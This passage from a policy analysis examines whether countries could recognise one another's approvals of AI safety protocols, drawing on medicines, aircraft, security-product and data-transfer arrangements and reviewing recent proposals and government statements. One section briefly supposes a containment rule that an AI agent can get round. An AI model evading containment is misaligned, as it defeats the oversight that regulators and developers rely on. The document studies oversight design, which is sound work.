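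The Commission approved a replacement, the Privacy Shield, in 2016. The US had added an ombudsperson to handle complaints about surveillance, but the Court struck down the Privacy Shield too, in July 2020. The Court concluded that American law still did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies.

In both cases, the main problem was what American law allowed the government to do with Facebook's data, which no promise by Facebook could limit. The Commission had twice approved an arrangement that left this problem largely unresolved, perhaps because both sides badly wanted the trade to continue.

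The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. President Biden had first ordered intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and had set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. In October he appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier arrangements.

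The General Court left the framework in force, but judged it on the facts as they stood in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the American body that reviews how the agencies follow the new rules. This left the board without enough members to make formal decisions. The framework also depends on an executive order, which a president can change without Congress. The Commission must monitor such developments and can suspend or repeal its finding if protection falls too low.

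### The conditions for recognition

The four arrangements share several features, but in different forms.

| Condition | Medicines | Security products | Aircraft | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard | Similar rules on manufacturing | One international standard | Compatible rules, with differences set out in annexes | European law is the measure |
| Comparable authorities | Yes, once each has passed an assessment | Yes, among members that issue certificates | Yes | Only in part |
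| Peer assessment | Audits that the other side can observe | Observed certifications, then reassessment | Each may join the other's internal quality checks | The Commission assesses the other country alone |
| Information exchange | Inspection reports within 30 days of a request, and alerts | Certificates and technical cooperation | Accident data on request, and other safety data | Mostly through periodic reviews |
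| Safeguard clause | Refuse a document or inspect the factory | Refuse for legal or national security reasons | Take immediate safety measures | Regulators can investigate complaints and go to court |
| Way to suspend | One inspectorate at a time | A certification body can lose its status | Disputed findings, after 30 days' notice | The Commission can suspend, and the Court can annul |

A fully common standard helps mutual recognition but is not essential to it. Drug regulators and aviation authorities manage with compatible rules because they can read the reports behind a foreign decision and ask questions about them. Recognition under the Common Criteria depends more on a shared standard, because a buyer may see little beyond the certificate and its assurance level.

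Mutual recognition requires the authorities to want roughly the same outcome. American and French drug inspectors may use different checklists, but both want the factory to make clean tablets. The EU and the US, however, disagree about how far intelligence agencies may go in collecting foreigners' data, so better procedures for transferring data have not resolved the dispute.

Peer assessment takes a lot of time and staff. The EU and the US began discussing the new arrangement on medicines about three years before they announced it in 2017, and the FDA needed more than two further years to assess all the European inspectorates, even though both sides had decades of experience inspecting drug factories. The alternative is to promise recognition first and check afterwards, which the EU and the US had tried without success in 1998.

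A right to information is not enough if the foreign authority doesn't know what to ask for. The aircraft treaty entitled EASA to accident data on request, but EASA had no reason to ask about MCAS before the first crash. The medicines arrangement partly avoids this problem by requiring each side to send alerts about defects and counterfeits without waiting for a request. But a regulator can send an alert only after someone in its own country has noticed a problem.

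Every arrangement lets the receiving side protect its own public, which probably makes recognition easier to agree to. EASA could accept most of the FAA's work because it could still ground an aircraft if the FAA turned out to be wrong. A country that had to honour foreign approvals whatever it later learned would have good reason to recognise very few.

Arrangements differ in how much disruption follows when they are suspended or struck down. If the FDA loses confidence in one EU country's inspectorate, factories in the other 26 countries are unaffected. Aircraft approvals issued before a suspension remain valid unless an authority takes separate safety action. But when the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, it allowed no transition period, so more than 5,000 participating companies had to find another legal basis for their data transfers immediately or stop them.

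## Could one country's approval of an AI safety protocol be accepted in another?

No country can accept another's approval of a safety protocol today, because no authority issues such approvals. National institutes already use one another's test methods, and they could begin to rely on some of one another's results before countries accept one another's approvals. To recognise a foreign assessor, they would first have to check its competence and independence, as drug regulators do. Accepting a foreign approval as final would also require governments to agree on how much risk to tolerate.

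### Test methods

An institute takes little risk when it adopts a foreign test method, because it still runs the test itself. US AISI used the British Inspect software in 2024, and in July 2026 the Network's members agreed on written advice for automated tests.

That advice still lets testers choose many of their own prompts and settings, so two institutes can follow it and get different scores. The members of the Common Criteria arrangement reduced a similar problem by writing shared requirements for each type of security product.

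AI institutes could do the same for hacking tests. They would have to specify the type of target, the agent's tools, the computing limit, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. If they published the exact tasks, developers could train models to pass them, so the institutes might standardize only the difficulty of the tasks and each keep some tasks private.

The Network's members could start on this now without new laws. They would find it harder to agree on tests of safeguards, and harder still to agree on studies of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

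### Test results

AI institutes could accept the facts in foreign test results and draw their own conclusions, as medicines regulators do with foreign inspection reports. If CAISI found that a new model solved 18 of 40 hacking challenges, UK AISI could accept that figure and still decide for itself how much danger the model poses to British hospitals.

UK AISI would need the records behind the figure, but CAISI's agreement with the developer might not let CAISI share them. Developers could solve this by naming in each agreement the foreign institutes that may see the results.

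UK AISI would also need grounds to trust CAISI's testing in general. The Network's 2024 pilot exercise is almost the only public evidence so far on whether different institutes get the same score when they run the same test.

Institutes could gather better evidence with little effort. For example, two institutes could test the same publicly downloadable model twice a year without seeing each other's scores, then compare the results. If the scores regularly agreed within the stated margins of error, each institute would have some reason to believe the other's score for a model it could not access itself.

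Any acceptance would have to lapse quickly, because a developer can update its model overnight, whereas a drug factory that passes an inspection in May probably has much the same equipment in June. A host country should therefore accept a result only for the version the foreign institute tested, unless someone shows that an update made little difference.

Within these limits, institutes could start relying on one another's results now, at least for tests they can describe openly. If a test drew on secret knowledge of weapons, the host would have to rely mostly on the other government's word.

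### Assessors

The FDA required European drug inspectorates to have legal powers, trained staff and enough resources. By that standard, neither UK AISI nor CAISI would qualify as an assessor, because neither can compel an inspection or punish anyone.

The EU's AI Office has legal powers but a shorter record of testing than UK AISI. When Thurnherr and colleagues compared the two in March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had done no technical evaluations.

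Governments could begin by deciding only whether an institute is a competent laboratory for one kind of test, a role that requires no power to punish anybody. American experts could watch UK AISI run a hacking test, and British experts could watch CAISI run one, as Common Criteria members watch a new certification body. As far as public documents show, the institutes have no such scheme for advanced models, so they are not yet ready to recognise one another as assessors.

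Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets the EU authorise a body in another country to do the work of a European assessment body. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard.

Article 39 of the EU AI Act belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, such as AI that identifies people from their faces. It does not cover general-purpose models, which have their own chapter. The Commission supervises the developers of those models directly, so they do not go through an outside assessment body. Even if Britain and the EU signed an agreement under Article 39, UK AISI could not use it to approve OpenAI's or Anthropic's protocol for the European market.

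Article 92 may be more useful, since it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. The Commission could perhaps appoint some foreign specialists, but it would still make the decision itself.

### Approval decisions

An approval combines findings of fact with a judgement about acceptable danger. A foreign authority could accept a competent auditor's findings of fact, such as whether a developer ran every test that its protocol requires. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 should begin to produce such findings.

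Deciding whether a protocol would stop a release at the right level of danger takes judgement, and governments have no common standard for it. Mutual recognition of whole approvals is therefore not practical now, and better testing alone will not make it so.

If countries started approving protocols, a host country could accept the home authority's findings of fact and set its own conditions for release. It would also need the right to block a model immediately. Aviation authorities already work much like this, and Europe used a similar right when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

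### What the main proposals would require of states

#### Oxford's plan for the EU and the UK

Thurnherr and colleagues wrote their brief for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They sort the possible joint work of the EU AI Office and UK AISI into four levels:

- **Collaboration:** staff from both bodies solve a problem together.
- **Coordination:** each body adapts its work to fit the other's.
- **Communication:** they share information, without expecting the other to change anything.
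- **Separation:** each works alone, for example because the material is too sensitive.

Under collaboration, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the two bodies "mutually recognise evaluation results". Under coordination, they suggest aligning the methods for setting and measuring risk thresholds, so that each body could recognise the other's risk measurements. Each side would still choose its own thresholds. Britain could then accept a European measurement of how much a model helps hackers but still allow a release that the EU would block.

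They would keep evaluations separate when these need sensitive information or special access to a model, and they propose holding joint evaluations after release. Recognition would therefore help least with pre-release tests, when a foreign government has the most to gain from a warning. Where test methods are uncertain, they want both bodies to interpret the results independently.

British researchers work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, while the EU receives safety and security reports from developers. One proposal is a "crosswalk" that would show which parts of a safety case correspond to parts of an EU report, so a developer could reuse its evidence.

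None of this would bind either side. For work on evaluations, the brief recommends starting with a memorandum of understanding and leaves the details to later proposals. It does not explain, for instance, when one body could refuse the other's result.

#### A common measuring stick

In 2024, CSIS recommended that the Network's members agree on definitions and test methods, but it did not recommend mutual recognition. These would give regulators a common way to assess models. Each government could then decide how safe a model had to be, according to its own tolerance for risk.

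In a report funded by Microsoft, CSIS worried that without mutual recognition, a company might have to prove its product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. Large developers would gain from fewer separate tests, but the concern is still reasonable because repeated tests also take up the time of government experts, who are scarce.

CSIS also compared the institutes to the American road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. Buyers can use the stars to choose a car. A foreign government could likewise use an institute's rating of a model without promising to admit that model to its market.

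The recommendations would not bind states. CSIS advised members to start with a few achievable projects, meet about every six months and eventually give more say to those that contributed most. It expected the US and the UK to lead on that basis. If the Network later set rules for recognition, giving the largest contributors more say would leave much of the control with the US, the developers' main home country.

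#### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes much stronger obligations. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. To be certified, a country would have to put international safety standards into law and show that it could enforce them.

In the version they sketch, each country would require three kinds of licence:

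- Developers would need one to build and release a model above a set amount of training computation, for example 10²⁴ operations. They would have to describe the training process, data and hardware in advance.
- Companies that train such models would need one for the business as a whole. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had followed the rules in the past.
- Large data centres, such as those with more than 1,000 specialised chips, would need one to operate. They could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

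The plan's example of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the EU's current threshold for its strictest duties, but the plan allows for changes as training becomes more efficient.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In the stricter version, a country would have to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified.

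This plan would make enforcement the default. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather another bear the burden. Under the plan, they would have to change the rules to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could break down if a large market left.

Certification is the most ambitious version of recognising an assessor, because a certificate would show a host country that the home regulator was competent. Certification would be a condition for trade, but host countries would not have to admit every model that a certified country had licensed. If a country such as Kenya could not afford its own regulator, it could ask the certifying organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

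The plan would need new laws in every participating country, and the United States would have to take part for it to cover most leading developers. No such organisation exists. A smaller group of like-minded countries could start sooner and share more information, but countries outside it would have less reason to respect its standards.

### Would recognition work in practice?

About five years passed between the first EU-US talks on drug inspections and the FDA's last assessment of a European inspectorate. In that time, an AI developer can rewrite its protocol several times and release many new models. An agreement to recognise a particular protocol might be out of date before it took effect.

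Governments can avoid making a new agreement for each protocol by recognising the body that does the reviews. The FDA recognised foreign inspectorates, so it did not need a new agreement for each factory. Trager and colleagues similarly separate the structure of their proposed organisation from its technical standards, and want governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit while experts keep working on the standards.

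Accepting another country's approval makes sense only while the body that granted it remains competent and independent. An AI institute would probably need an audit every year, much more often than a European drug inspectorate does.

#### Acceptable risk

One government may accept a risk that another would not. Both CSIS and the Oxford brief therefore propose that countries share measurements but set their own thresholds. That works fairly well for released products. Canada could accept an American test of a model and still insist on stronger safeguards in the version that Canadians use.

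Accepting another country's approval works less well for training, where one set of containment rules has to protect everybody. A host country can refuse the finished model, but by then its public has already faced the risks of training it.

Measurements also involve political choices. An institute that tests for hacking and ignores manipulation has decided which dangers matter. A foreign authority should therefore ask for both the scores and a list of what the institute did not test.

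#### Secret evidence

Drug and aviation regulators can build trust by reading one another's reports, but an AI institute may not be able to share a report on biological weapons, and a developer will want to protect its training methods. CSIS noted in 2024 that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models.

Trager and colleagues offer a partial answer from nuclear inspections. After the Gulf War, inspectors learned of secret nuclear sites in Iraq, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to consider intelligence from national governments. To protect this intelligence, the agency made staff sign nondisclosure agreements, let only a few people see it and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the agency's head in private.

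AI institutes could let a few foreign experts with security clearance examine the evidence behind a sensitive test. But Trager and colleagues expect the leading countries would still withhold some information. A country could recommend a safety standard without explaining why, though other countries would be less likely to follow it.

The plan also reduces the need to share information, because home regulators would inspect the most advanced companies. That protects commercial and military secrets, but it gives other countries less chance to check whether the home regulator is doing its job.

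#### Favouring home companies

A government may be lenient with companies that bring it jobs, tax revenue and strategic power. After the September dispute over British access to new models, a host that relied on CAISI would have to consider whether CAISI felt free to report unfavorable findings.

A host government could use a safety review to delay a foreign competitor or learn how its models work. Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain leading developers' technology.

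Observed audits, a right to repeat a sample of the tests, and a duty to give reasons for refusing a result would all help. The US has a comparable check in aviation, where its Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment of whether other countries meet international safety standards, in addition to the work of the UN's aviation agency. Such checks on AI institutes would probably catch one that changed its scores, but would be less likely to catch one that skipped a test because it feared the result.

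### One missed flaw in many countries

Recognition can also spread a mistake, because a country that accepts another's approval also accepts any serious flaw the review missed, such as a containment rule that an agent can get round. Nobody has measured how often institutes miss such flaws.

Suppose a protocol has a flaw, and Britain and Canada would each have a 20% chance of missing it in a review. If Britain reviews the protocol and Canada accepts the British review, there is a 20% chance that neither country finds the flaw. If Canada also does its own review and the two are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

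Real reviews would rarely be independent. Reviewers who use the same software and read the same documents from the developer will tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, and the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, the chance that both miss it is 12% (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8).

| Arrangement (illustration only) | Reviews needed | Chance that nobody finds the flaw |
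|---|---|---|
| Canada accepts the British review | 1 | 20% |
| Two reviews with correlation 0.5 | 2 | 12% |
| Two independent reviews | 2 | 4% |

If one review catches 80 of 100 flaws in a protocol, a second, equally good review would catch 16 more if it was independent of the first, or 8 more if the correlation between them was 0.5. A third independent review would catch only about three more, so there is much less reason for ten countries to do ten reviews than for a second country to do one.

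Separate reviews reduce the overall danger only if an institute that finds the flaw warns the others, or if the developer then fixes it everywhere. If ten countries review the protocol independently, keep their findings secret and act on them only in their own markets, there is an 89% chance that at least one lets the flaw through. A single review recognised by all ten has only a 20% chance of missing the flaw, but a miss lets it through in every country. Under either arrangement, an average of two countries out of ten would approve the flawed protocol.

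If a thorough review took ten experts six weeks, ten countries reviewing the same protocol separately would use 600 weeks of expert time. The developer's safety staff would have to answer many of the same questions ten times, and an urgent improvement might have to wait for the slowest reviewer.

Two reviews that use different methods would probably be a sensible compromise for the most dangerous models, provided that other countries could see both. This conflicts somewhat with the effort to make every institute test the same way. Common methods make scores easier to compare, but they also make all the institutes more likely to miss the same flaw. Institutes could reduce this problem by sharing a core set of tests and adding some of their own.

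### What governments said in late 2026

Britain and Canada came closest to using the language of recognition. On 13 October, they renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".

Recognising a security practice as good, such as a way of protecting a model from theft, is a much smaller commitment than accepting another country's decision about a developer. The two governments also said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which could help each judge the other's competence, but they did not promise to accept each other's results or approvals.

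They did agree to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, where appropriate. The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing group made up of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Using its channels could make secret evidence easier to exchange, but six of the Network's ten members are outside the group.

#### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France chaired an online meeting that produced a declaration on AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Only Canada and France are members of the Network in their own right. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, but the US government is not on the list.

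The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also said the Network could help make methods and results easier to compare.

These measures would make it easier for one institute to rely on another's work. But the commitment on evaluation does not oblige a country to accept a foreign result. Under it, developers are to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, with those authorities overseeing them. Each authority would decide for itself whether to recognise a foreign standard.

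The governments also published slightly different texts. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits it. Verification would matter a great deal to a country that had to rely on someone else's review. Libnanews (2026) reported that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

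#### Britain and Japan

Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined Macron's meeting, but the UK is not among the listed signatories. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that he offered UK AISI's expertise, promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and wanted to advance international AI standards. The account mentions no plan for mutual recognition.

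The G20 includes both the US and China and normally works by consensus. Britain may be able to win broad support there for common terms or test methods. Persuading every member to accept foreign approvals would be much harder, so a smaller group would be a better place to try that.

Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also took part. She said that countries shared the goal of safe AI but might take different approaches, including to oversight, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026). Japan did not join the declaration. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the next day that the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach.

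Takaichi offered closer cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing, with help from Japan's institute, but did not commit to accepting foreign reviews. Her position does not rule out recognition, since countries with different laws can find each other's protections good enough, as Japan and the EU did for personal data in 2019.

#### The United States

The US has been the most openly opposed to global rules. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Earlier that year, both the US and the UK had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, as Thurnherr and colleagues noted.

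This policy would rule out American membership of anything like the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, but not necessarily an agreement between two countries. The US already has such agreements on drug inspections and aircraft, and American developers would save time if foreign authorities accepted some of CAISI's tests. In return, those authorities would want to see CAISI's records and watch its staff at work, and the US government has made no public commitment to allow either.
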